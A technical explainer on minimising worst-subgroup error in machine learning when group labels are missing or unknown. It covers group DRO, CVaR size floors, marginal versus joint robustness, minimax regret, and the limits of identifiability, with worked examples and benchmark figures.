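# Minimising worst-subgroup error when the subgroups are unknown

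## How good average accuracy can hide a badly served group

A machine-learning model learns to make predictions from past examples, and its developers usually judge it by its average performance over everyone it will serve. Suppose each prediction has a loss of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and the average loss is 0.1 for 90% of people and 0.9 for the other 10%. The overall average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A developer who looks only at this average would probably release the model, even though it is wrong 90% of the time for one person in ten. Research on worst-subgroup error aims to reduce the loss for that 10%, which is much harder when nobody has recorded who belongs to the group, or when nobody suspects that it exists.

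### Risk, subgroup risk and the goal

Write ℓ(h(x), y) for the loss of a model h on an input x whose right answer is y. The model's risk is its expected loss over the whole population:

R(h) = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ]

With 0-1 loss, which counts an error as 1 and a right answer as 0, the risk is simply the error rate. Training normally uses a smoother substitute such as log loss, because small changes to a model rarely change a count of errors. The subgroup risk is the same expectation restricted to one part g of the population:

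R_g(h) = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) | (x, y) in g ]

If the groups do not overlap and together cover everybody, the overall risk is the sum of the subgroup risks, each multiplied by its group's share of the population. In the opening example, halving the loss of the badly served tenth, from 0.9 to 0.45, lowers the average by 0.045, exactly as much as cutting the majority's loss from 0.1 to 0.05. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples, so it gives no priority to the first improvement, which matters more to the people concerned.

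Worst-subgroup error is the highest subgroup risk among the groups under consideration, and the goal is to find the model, within some permitted class H, that makes it as small as possible:

minimise over h in H: the maximum over g in G of R_g(h)

Here G is the collection of groups, and the main difficulty is not knowing which groups it contains. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for low overall risk combined with high worst-group risk. Its leading example is a speech recogniser that does well overall but badly on minority accents.

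They also argue that the disparity can reinforce itself. People who get poor service stop using it, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the retrained model serves them worse. In their simulation, two clusters of users start out equal in number, with similar and high accuracy. Chance leaves one cluster with slightly less data, ERM then fits the larger cluster better, and after 500 rounds the data contain almost nobody from the smaller one. In a simpler case, one group is at −1, another is at 1, and the model outputs a single number under squared-error loss. Zero serves both groups equally well, but if users stay with probability e^(−loss), that balance is unstable and any small difference in numbers grows. This assumes that dissatisfied users can leave. A patient whose hospital relies on a poor model often cannot, so the harm persists without showing up as a loss of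 users.

### How large the gap is on common benchmarks

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the most widely used test case. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The model must identify the bird type. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Combining bird type and background gives four groups, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

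The CelebA training set contains 162,770 celebrity portraits. The model classifies hair as blond or dark, and the groups combine hair colour with gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 pictures. In CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions, such as Black, LGBTQ or Muslim. One comment can mention several identities, so the groups overlap.

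Coloured MNIST is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits tinted red or green, and the task is to predict whether each digit is below five. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, which limits a model that uses only shape to about 75% accuracy. The training data come from two environments (conditions of data collection), in which colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. In the test data it agrees 10% of the time, so a model that relied on colour does far worse than guessing. Finally, UCI Adult contains records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Researchers can use its columns for sex, race, age and education to group the same people in many different ways.

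The table gives accuracies for models trained by ERM. Three further datasets with medical records or images come from *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). The task in MultiNLI, which Sagawa and colleagues also used, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never".

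| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| CivilComments | 85.4% | 63.2% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 88.6% | 41.7% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive-care records) | 80.0% | 72.1% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
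| GRACE (heart patients) | 95.1% | 93.3% | Gourabathina and colleagues |

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy ranges from under two points to more than fifty, and a reader could not guess its size from the average column. The figures also depend on the details of training and scoring. On Waterbirds, for instance, Gourabathina and colleagues report 84.1% average accuracy and 69.1% worst-group accuracy for ERM.

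### Group DRO, the standard method when labels exist

When every training example has a group label, the usual remedy is group DRO, a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). DRO minimises the worst expected loss over an uncertainty set, which is a set of distributions that might describe the data the model will be used on. In group DRO, this set contains all mixtures of the labelled groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, and the objective reduces to the maximum over groups given above. Group DRO uses the group labels only in training, and the trained model takes only x as input.

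The training algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight for each group. At every step it

1. picks a group at random and draws an example from it;
2. multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights move, and rescales all the weights to sum to one;
3. adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

In the opening example, suppose the two groups start with equal weights and η = 1. After one draw from each, with a loss of 0.1 for the large group and 0.9 for the small one, the small group weighs about 2.2 times as much as the large one. After five draws from each, if nothing else changed, it would weigh about 55 times as much. For convex losses, the method provably approaches the best achievable worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of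 steps. The method adds less than 5% to the running time.

On large neural networks, however, group DRO at first did only about as well as ERM. A network with enough parameters can fit every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and once the training loss is near zero in all groups, there is no worst group left to give more weight. Group DRO did much better with regularisation, meaning any restraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. With a strong penalty on large parameters, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, against 21.3% and 37.8% for ERM under the same penalty. This comparison slightly overstates the gain because the penalty hurts ERM, but the gain is still large against the 60.0% and 41.1% that ERM scored without it. When training was cut short instead of using a penalty, the gain came with a drop of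 one to three points in average accuracy.

A simpler idea is to give each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. Sagawa and colleagues found that this did almost as well as group DRO on the two image datasets but worse than plain ERM on MultiNLI, where it seems to have overemphasised the rare group. A group's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. For convex problems, some fixed set of weights reproduces the group DRO solution, but finding it requires solving the DRO problem, and for neural networks such weights may not exist.

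### Why the aim is a low worst loss and not equal losses

Much of the literature on algorithmic fairness tries to close gaps between groups. Minimising the worst group's loss often narrows these gaps too, but it can leave a gap when one group is inherently harder to predict. Suppose no model can get below a loss of 0.3 for group A, because the available features are poor predictors of its outcomes, while group B can reach 0.1. No model can then beat losses of 0.3 and 0.1 on the worst-group criterion. To equalise the losses, a developer would have to make the model worse for B, raising its loss to 0.3, without helping anyone in A.

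*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) proves in general that a model minimising the worst group's loss does at least as well for every group as any model in the same class with equal loss across groups. An equal-loss model's common loss is also its worst loss, so it cannot be lower than the smallest worst loss achievable in the class. Under the model that achieves this minimum, no group's loss exceeds it. The paper also requires Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other model in the class can be better for one group without being worse for another. Without this requirement, a model could be needlessly inaccurate on the better-served groups and still count as optimal.

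With three groups, reducing the gap in losses can harm the worst-off group. If the losses change from 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, the gap between the highest and lowest falls from 0.4 to 0.3, but the highest loss rises from 0.5 to 0.6. There may still be legal or political reasons to insist on equality. Martinez and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers, who can always worsen the model's performance on the better-served groups afterwards. Their analysis also assumes that the labels are trustworthy. If past discrimination has distorted a group's recorded outcomes, a low loss for that group means that the model reproduces the distortion, and neither minimising the gap nor minimising the highest loss helps.

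### The moral motive and two objections

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for attending to the worst-off. His difference principle holds, roughly, that a society should arrange its inequalities so that the worst-off group does as well as possible. Hashimoto and colleagues apply this principle to predictive accuracy, which they treat as the resource to distribute. They also borrow Rawls's claim that such an arrangement is stable because the people at the bottom have reason to consent to it and keep it going. This fits their concern with users who leave.

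One objection is that the principle requires extreme aversion to risk. Rawls asks what people would choose if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. Such a person might have to choose between the model from the opening example and one that gives everybody a loss of 0.85. The second is better under the worst-group criterion, because 0.85 is less than 0.9, but choosing it moves nine people in ten from good service to terrible service in order to reduce the tenth person's loss by 0.05. Only somebody who acted as if they were certain to be in the worst-served tenth would choose it. On the image and language benchmarks, average accuracy falls by only a few points, so the dilemma is seldom this stark, but the objective sets no limit on how far it can fall. A developer who accepts the objection can put a limit on the average loss and minimise the worst group's loss within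 it.

The other objection concerns who the worst-off are. For Rawls, they share a social position and the poor prospects that go with it. A model's worst group is whichever set of people has the highest loss, and it may match no social position. In *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026), an automated search of the Adult data found a group of people without a PhD who had medium to high capital gains. A logistic regression misclassified 20% of them, substantially more than a rival model did. They may have cause to complain about the model, but people with capital gains of that size are not among the least advantaged. Membership can also change each time the model is retrained, and people who do not know they belong to a group can hardly consent on its behalf. I would therefore not rest the whole case on Rawls.

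The argument is strongest when the badly served group also suffers lasting disadvantage. In other cases the concern is more practical, because errors that are tolerable when they affect 10% of the population become a general failure if the population shifts towards the affected group.

### Why group labels are missing

The most obvious reason subgroups go unlabelled is cost. Somebody has to ask people which group they belong to, or pay annotators, who make mistakes. Other groups are discovered only after a model is deployed. Gourabathina and colleagues mention imaging models that perform well on a broad disease label but fail on a rare subtype. Groups also change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, new variants, vaccination and earlier infections kept changing which patients a hospital needed to distinguish.

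The law also imposes limits. In the European Union, Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation, quoted in CED (2026), prohibits the processing of data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other matters unless an exception applies. The AI Act formerly provided an exception only for providers of high-risk systems that needed to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", replaced that rule with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that deploy such systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*. Under the conditions set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised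 data, are inadequate for the purpose. It may not pass the sensitive data on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The newly covered organisations have no duty to look for bias. As methods that work without labels improve, it will arguably become harder to show that collecting labels is strictly necessary.

The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024) explains that US lenders may not ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, apart from exceptions such as self-tests. However, under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*, lenders covered by the mortgage-disclosure law generally must collect race, ethnicity and sex for certain home loans. An April 2026 rule removed liability for disparate impact from the regulation that limits these questions, but the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists no change to the limits themselves.

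### Unlabelled groups and groups nobody has conceived of

A lender that may not ask about race still knows that race matters and lacks only the labels. It can look for a correlated attribute, or commission a small labelled sample for testing. Sagawa and colleagues tried something similar on CelebA. They withheld the gender label and gave group DRO a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, together with four irrelevant ones such as glasses and smiling. With the resulting 64 groups, the method still achieved 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender label and 37.8% for ERM.

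Developers cannot choose a proxy or commission a sample for a group that nobody has thought of, and an audit of known groups will pass the model. They also cannot count on group DRO over the known groups to protect the rest. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any population of two or more groups contains at least one group such that, if it is left out of the objective, either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups or some optimal group DRO model serves the omitted group worse than ERM does. This does not mean that every omitted group suffers, and their experiments show that group DRO can also help groups left out of the objective. On CivilComments, group DRO with labels for a single identity scored between 62.9% and 66.7% on the worst of all the identity groups, while ERM scored 48.0%.

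Those omitted identities resemble the known one, though, and somebody had to think of them to compute the score. In every benchmark in the table, the groups are likewise hidden from the algorithm but known to the people who evaluate it. A developer who wants to protect groups that nobody has listed needs a guarantee that covers all groups of some general kind, such as all those that make up at least a certain share of the population.

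## Choosing which groups the guarantee should cover

Before training, a developer must choose G, the collection of groups over which the worst-subgroup objective takes its maximum. A wider collection leaves fewer people out, but a very wide one can make the model lose most of its accuracy. The main options are to cover only the groups already known, every group that makes up at least a certain share of the population, or only those large groups whose members the input features identify.

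### Protecting only the known groups

A short list of groups gives training a precise target, and the law may require a developer to protect particular groups. When the list is complete, methods that use group labels can also be the better choice, as Gourabathina and colleagues concede in presenting a method that works without labels.

According to *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), researchers mostly choose groups because annotations for them exist or because fairness towards them is a social goal. In medicine this often means "white" and "non-white", men and women, or a few broad age bands. Neither reason has much to do with why a model fails. If an X-ray model fails on images from one type of scanner, those images will be spread across every age band, and the error rate in each band may look acceptable.

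Leaving a group out can also harm it. The proposition from Gourabathina and colleagues mentioned earlier rests on an argument about averages. With unlimited data, ERM picks the model with the lowest average risk. If another model had different group risks but was no worse for any group, it would have to be better for at least one. Its average risk, which is a weighted sum of the group risks, would then be lower than ERM's, which is impossible. So any model whose group risks differ from ERM's must be worse for some group.

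When the best group DRO model for the complete list has different group risks from ERM, some group C has a higher risk under it than under ERM. Suppose the developer drops C from the objective. The lowest achievable worst-group risk among the remaining groups then either stays the same or falls. If it stays the same, the old model is still optimal for those groups, and C's risk under it is higher than under ERM. If it falls, C's risk under the new model must be at least as high as under the old one, because otherwise the new model would have a lower worst-group risk on the complete list than the optimum. When the best group DRO model has the same group risks as ERM, a similar argument applies to the group with the lowest risk under ERM.

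The proposition shows that such a group exists, but the result does not extend to every omitted group, as a small example shows. Groups A, B and C make up 60%, 20% and 20% of a population. ERM gives them losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the only other available model gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. With all three groups in the objective, group DRO picks the ERM model, because its worst loss is 0.3 rather than 0.6. If C is left out, group DRO picks the other model, and C's loss triples. Leaving out only A or only B does not change the choice of model, so no group is harmed.

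How often real omissions resemble C is an empirical question. Gourabathina and colleagues simulated a conflict in which one spurious feature agrees with the label in the known groups and opposes it in an unknown group, while a second feature does the reverse. In the twelve settings they tabulate, group DRO was between 6 and 40 percentage points less accurate than ERM on the unknown group. In one setting its accuracy was 44.8%, worse than chance, against 85.1% for ERM. The test was harsh on group DRO, which gave no weight to the unknown group's examples, while ERM could learn from them. On real chest X-rays, group DRO did better than ERM. With labels for race alone, it reached 69.6% accuracy on the worst group by race and gender combined, against 41.7% for ERM. The known and omitted groups in that data contain many of the same people, so training that helps one also helps the other.

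### Protecting every group above a size floor

A developer can instead set a size floor α and require protection for every group whose share of the population is at least α, whatever its members have in common. Low average risk already provides a little of this protection. If losses are never negative, a group with share w cannot have an average loss above R(h)/w, because its members alone would then push the overall average above R(h). *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper on self-improving AI agents, starts from a bound of this form. For the badly served tenth in the opening example, the bound is 0.18/0.1 = 1.8, which is uninformative when no loss can exceed 1.

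A tighter limit comes from working out which group is the worst. Fix a model and take any group with a share of exactly α. If somebody outside the group has a higher loss than somebody inside it, swapping the two raises the group's average. No swap can raise it further once the group consists of the share α of people with the highest losses. A larger group would have to include people with lower or equal losses, which cannot raise the average either. The worst group that the floor allows is therefore the worst-served share α of the population, and its average loss is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that is also common in portfolio management:

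CVaR_α(h) = inf over η of { η + E[ (ℓ(h(x), y) − η)+ ] / α }

Here (z)+ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and η is a threshold. To see where the formula comes from, take any group g with a share of at least α, and any value of η. Then

E[ℓ | g] = η + E[ℓ − η | g] ≤ η + E[(ℓ − η)+ | g] ≤ η + E[(ℓ − η)+] / α

The first inequality leaves out the people in g whose loss is below η. The second holds because the group's total excess over η is at most the whole population's, and the group's share is at least α. Every η therefore gives an upper bound that holds for all covered groups. The bound is lowest when η is the loss at the edge of the worst-served share α. Everybody in the worst group then has a loss of at least η and everybody outside it at most η, so both inequalities become equalities.

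In the opening example, suppose that each person in the large group has a loss of 0.1 and each person in the small group, which is a tenth of the population, has a loss of 0.9. At α = 0.2, the worst group consists of the small group and an equal number of other people, so its average loss is 0.5. The formula with η = 0.1 gives the same value: 0.1 + (0.1 × 0.8)/0.2 = 0.5. At α = 0.1, the worst group is the small group alone, and the formula gives 0.1 + 0.08/0.1 = 0.9. At α = 1, the formula gives the overall average, 0.18.

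A floor of 0.2 thus gives a worst-case loss of 0.5, even though one person in ten has a loss of 0.9. To avoid this, the developer must set the floor no higher than the share of the smallest group that needs protection. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) gives the equivalent rule for a training set of N examples. If every demographic group makes up at least a share α of the set, the worst group's average loss cannot exceed the average of the Nα largest losses.

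The main advantage of a size floor is that nobody has to describe the groups. It covers combinations that a list would probably miss, such as women of a particular nationality, if they are large enough. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of fairness methods for incomplete demographic data, describes worst-case protection as especially helpful for such combinations, but reports that it does not necessarily bring groups closer to parity.

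The ceiling is valid but often far above any real group's loss, because a group with a 20% share will hardly ever consist of exactly the worst-served 20%. Smaller floors also require more data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* proves that, in the worst case, no method can estimate CVaR at a floor of α from n examples with an error smaller than the order of 1/√(αn). Estimating it at a floor of 5% can therefore take about twenty times as much data as estimating an average equally well.

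### Whether the outcome may help define a group

The worst-served share α consists of the people with the highest losses, and a loss depends on both the input x and the right answer y. Under a size floor, a group can therefore be defined partly by the outcome. For example, "applicants who look safe and then default" counts as a group, as does "applicants under 25".

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, study a narrower guarantee, in which group membership may depend only on the input features. They call this marginal DRO, as opposed to joint DRO, in which membership may also depend on the outcome. The CVaR formula is the same, except that the expected loss at each input, m(x) = E[ℓ | x], replaces the individual loss. This averages out random variation in the outcome before the worst group is selected, so the worst-group loss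 under marginal DRO is never higher than under joint DRO.

The difference can be large. Suppose the losses of 0.1 and 0.9 in the opening example are chances of a wrong answer, that each individual loss is 0 or 1, and that the features show who belongs to the badly served tenth but nothing else about who will get a wrong answer. The worst-group error rates are then:

| Size floor α | Groups defined by features | Groups defined by features and outcome |
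|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In the right-hand column, the worst group is a collection of the model's mistakes. Its error rate is the overall error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1, however the mistakes are distributed across the population. With 0-1 loss, this guarantee therefore gives a developer no reason to choose any model but the one with the lowest average error. A surrogate such as log loss avoids this problem because it also measures how wrong each prediction is.

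Noisy labels are still a problem with surrogate losses. In Coloured MNIST, a model that correctly classifies digits by shape gets every example with a flipped label wrong, and these examples form a group containing 25% of the data. They have the same kinds of shapes as the correctly labelled examples, so a model that uses only shape can do better on them only by doing worse on the others. If groups can be defined only by shape, every group has the same expected error rate of 25%.

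Noise can also keep a method from protecting a real minority. Duchi and colleagues simulate a population in which x lies between −1 and 0 for 15% of people and between 0 and 1 for the rest. The outcome is |x|, plus heavy random noise for the majority only, and the model must be a straight line through the origin. The ERM line has a slope of 1. Its average absolute error is 1 for the minority and about 0.8 for the majority, and all of the majority's error is noise. If groups can depend on the outcome as well as x, the worst 15% consists mainly of majority points that noise has moved far from the line, and the chosen line still fits the minority badly. If groups can depend only on x, the worst 15% is essentially the minority, and the chosen line fits both sides reasonably well.

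A guarantee for groups defined by features protects everybody only if people with the same recorded features have the same chance of each outcome. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime. Income and location also affect reoffending and differ between racial groups. If the data omit them, people from two racial groups can have identical recorded features but different rates of reoffending, and groups defined by features alone cannot separate them. The paper offers an extension that allows for such unrecorded influences, but its upper bound becomes looser the more they matter.

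This guarantee may also add nothing if the model is flexible enough. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021) point out in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* that under log loss and several similar losses, the best prediction for an input is the true probability of each label given that input. A model that can make any prediction at any input can therefore be the best for every group defined by features at once, and ERM finds it with unlimited data. Such groups conflict only when the model class is restricted, as with the straight line, or when data are limited.

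m(x) is also hard to estimate in practice, because it is an average over outcomes and most datasets record one outcome per input. Duchi and colleagues show that if annotators can label each of n inputs m times, the error in estimating the worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√min(n, m). Repeated labelling is feasible for online comments but not for patients, who each have a single outcome.

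On balance, groups defined by features alone suit tasks where annotators produce the label from the input itself, because unrecorded causes then have little effect on the label. For medical or financial outcomes, a developer who defines groups this way needs some reason to believe that the features capture what matters to the outcome.

### How small the floor can be

A developer might want to set the minimum group size very low if a lower minimum protects more people. Martinez and colleagues (2021) examine the case where the outcome may help to define a group. They treat the problem as a contest in which the developer chooses a model and an imagined adversary divides the population into groups, each with a share of at least α.

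The number of groups does not affect the worst-group loss. For any model, the adversary maximises that loss by filling one group with the people who have the highest losses until it reaches the minimum share, α. How the adversary divides everybody else does not change the maximum. Ten groups therefore give the same worst loss as two, provided α is small enough to allow ten. The developer has to choose only α and need not guess how many groups exist.

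The value of α matters a great deal, however. Under log loss, or under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, there is a critical size:

α* = K × E[ the smallest p(y | x) among the K labels ]

When the floor is α* or lower, the best model by the worst-group criterion assigns equal probability to all labels for every input. The proof assumes that the permitted class contains this uniform model.

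Suppose a task has two labels, and the rarer label has a 10% chance at every input. Which label is rarer may depend on the input. A model that predicts the more likely label at each input is right 90% of the time. The critical size is 2 × 0.1 = 20%. Among every 100 people with the same input, 10 have the rarer label. The adversary puts those 10 into the group with 10 of the other 90, and does the same at every input. The group then contains 20% of the population, and its labels split evenly at every input. The features therefore don't help predict labels within the group, and no model can have an average log loss there below log 2, or about 0.69. Giving each label a 50% chance achieves a loss of log 2 on every possible group, so no model has a lower worst-group loss. A model that gives the true probabilities, 10% and 90%, has a lower average loss over the whole population, 0.33 against 0.69,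 but its loss on the adversary's group is 1.20.

At floors below 20%, the adversary can use a smaller group with the same even split. At higher floors it runs out of people with the rarer label and has to add more with the common one, which makes the features informative again. The best model for this example then changes as follows:

| Size floor α | Probability the best model gives the rarer label | Worst-group log loss |
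|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 33% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.33 |

The model gives the true probability only at α = 1, which is ordinary training. At lower floors it exaggerates the chance of the rarer label. Its most likely answer stays correct for 90% of people until the floor falls to the critical size, so somebody who checked only accuracy would not notice the exaggeration until the model became useless.

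The same pattern appears in real data. On UCI Adult, Martinez and colleagues found that the worst group's log loss reached log 2 at a floor of roughly 30%. With their own training algorithm and a floor of 45%, accuracy was 80.2% for white people and 88.0% for Black people. With a floor of 15%, these figures fell to 52.3% and 52.5%. The worst groups also had the predicted make-up. White people with low incomes made up 64.2% of the data and white people with high incomes 21.4%, but their shares of the worst group at the 15% floor were almost equal, at 43.8% and 45.3%.

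The critical size depends on how uncertain the labels are. If the less likely label had a 1% chance at every input, the critical size would be 2%, and a developer could protect quite small groups. For a model that sees only the shapes in Coloured MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong, the critical size is 50%. Losses that penalise one kind of mistake more than another also have a critical size, although the size and the resulting trivial model may differ. If groups may depend only on features, the adversary cannot sort people by label, so this collapse does not occur.

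One way to choose α is to start from the highest worst-group loss that would be tolerable. Because the lowest achievable worst-group loss never rises as α increases, Martinez and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest α at which a model can meet that target. In the example above, a target log loss of 0.50 is achievable for groups that make up at least half the population, but not for smaller ones. In Martinez and colleagues' experiments, a model trained for one minimum group size did less well than possible at others. Broader protection also raises the loss for a group whose identity was known all along, and the next section examines by how much.

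### Subtracting what is achievable for each group

So far, a group's priority has depended on how high its loss is. A group can have a high loss because the model fits it poorly or because its outcomes are hard to predict, and better training helps only in the first case. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* that one very noisy group can dominate group DRO, which then optimises for that group regardless of how the others fare.

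The alternative is to compare each group's loss with the lowest loss that any permitted model achieves on that group. The difference is the group's regret, and the objective becomes:

minimise over h in H: the maximum over g in G of [ R_g(h) − min over h′ in H of R_g(h′) ]

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) illustrates the difference with two groups and a model that outputs a single number under squared-error loss. In the steady group, the right answer is always 0.1. In the noisy group, it is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so even the ideal estimate of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The model can output only 0.3 or 0.6.

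| Estimate | Loss, steady group | Loss, noisy group | Regret, steady group | Regret, noisy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO selects 0.6 because its worst loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Relative to 0.3, this lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.03 but raises the steady group's by 0.21. Minimax regret selects 0.3 because its largest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6. This value is also closer to the two groups' true averages taken together.

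Regret can mislead as well, and Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which DRO arguably chooses better. The first of three models has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, the second has 0.51 and 0.4, and the third has 0 and 1. Because the third model achieves a loss of 0 on the first group, the other two have regrets of 0.5 and 0.51 on that group. DRO picks the second model. Minimax regret picks the first, which lowers the first group's loss by 0.01 but raises the second group's from 0.4 to 0.9. Agarwal and Zhang note that this can happen in practice when the best models for different groups differ greatly, perhaps because of overfitting.

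The lowest achievable loss also depends on which data people chose to collect. If a hospital's records omit the measurements that would predict one group's illness, that group's lowest achievable loss will be high and its regret low, even though its patients get wrong diagnoses. Regret is a sound basis for comparing groups when the extra difficulty is real randomness, but when the difficulty comes from poor data, low regret conceals the group's high loss.

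The evidence so far suggests that minimising regret helps mainly when noise differs between groups. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) tested a faster variant of regret minimisation on CelebA. Its worst-group regret was slightly higher than group DRO's without added noise, but lower when some groups had noisier labels than others. The original method took almost twice as long as this variant because it trains extra models to find each group's lowest loss. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates those lowest losses during training, and proves that the estimation errors stay bounded.

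Both approaches need a list of groups so that they can compute the lowest achievable loss for each one, which makes regret a natural refinement when the groups are known. Regret fits poorly with a size floor that allows groups to be defined by the outcome. Such a floor may cover a group whose members all have the same label. A model that always predicts that label has zero loss on the group, so subtracting the lowest achievable loss changes nothing, however noisy the labels are.

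## Why infinite data still give only an approximate minimiser

A developer who has set a minimum group size can train a model to minimise the highest loss among all groups at least that large. The model will usually still have a higher worst-subgroup error than the best achievable. Part of this gap is estimation error from using a finite training set, and it shrinks as the developer collects more data. The rest remains however much data there is, because the data do not show which groups are real and because practical methods minimise an upper bound on the worst group's risk instead of the risk itself.

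### The part that more data removes

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, worked out how fast estimation error shrinks when groups may depend on both the features and the outcome. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution. Giving some examples t times their usual weight adds to this distance by an amount that grows like t^k, so a small k admits distributions that concentrate heavily on a few examples. With n training examples, the gap between the trained model's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks, up to a logarithmic factor, in proportion to

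n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), where k* = k/(k − 1)

When k is 2 or more, the error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. When k is 1.25, the rate is n^(−1/5), and cutting the error to a tenth takes 100,000 times as much. Duchi and Namkoong also prove that no method can beat these rates in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

The error tends to zero even at the slower rate, so with unlimited data the developer would have the exact minimiser of the worst-case objective. But that model need not minimise the loss on the worst real group.

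### Identical data from different groups

Suppose 80% of the people in a population have the value 0 and 20% have the value 1, and a model predicts every value with a single number θ under squared-error loss. The population has two groups, one containing 80% of the people and the other 20%. In one scenario, everyone in the large group has the value 0 and everyone in the small group has the value 1. In the other, each group has the same 80/20 mix of values as the whole population.

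When the groups are the zeros and the ones, their risks are θ² and (1 − θ)². The larger risk is minimised at θ = 0.5, where both are 0.25. When the groups have the same mix of zeros and ones, both have a risk of 0.8θ² + 0.2(1 − θ)², which equals 0.16 + (θ − 0.2)². This is minimised at θ = 0.2, where the risk is 0.16.

| | Groups are the zeros and the ones | Both groups have the 80/20 mix |
|---|---|---|
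| Best θ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Worst-group risk at the best θ | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Worst-group risk at θ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Worst-group risk at θ = 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

A list of the values looks the same in both scenarios, however long it is. A blind method, which has no information about the groups, must therefore choose the same θ in both. With a size floor of 0.2, the CVaR objective is the average loss over the fifth of the population with the highest losses. That fifth consists of ones if θ is below 0.5 and zeros if θ is above 0.5. The objective is therefore the larger of θ² and (1 − θ)², and minimising it gives θ = 0.5. This is the best choice if the groups are the zeros and the ones, but if the groups have the same mix of zeros and ones, it leaves the worst-group risk 0.09 higher than necessary.

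A different rule could only spread the shortfall more evenly between the two scenarios. Choosing θ = 0.44 gives a shortfall of about 0.06 in both, and any other value gives a larger shortfall in at least one.

The same ambiguity arises when evaluating a finished model. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data uniquely determines its value. In the example, the worst-group risk of θ = 0.2 is not identifiable, because 0.64 and 0.16 are both consistent with the data.

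Kallus and colleagues study an easier problem, in which the developer knows what the groups are but not which one each person belongs to. For example, a US lender may have a file of loan decisions with surnames and addresses, and census data show how race varies with them, but no file contains both the decision and the applicant's race. They prove that common measures of disparity between two groups are not identifiable from two such files alone, unless surname and address perfectly predict either the applicant's race or the outcomes.

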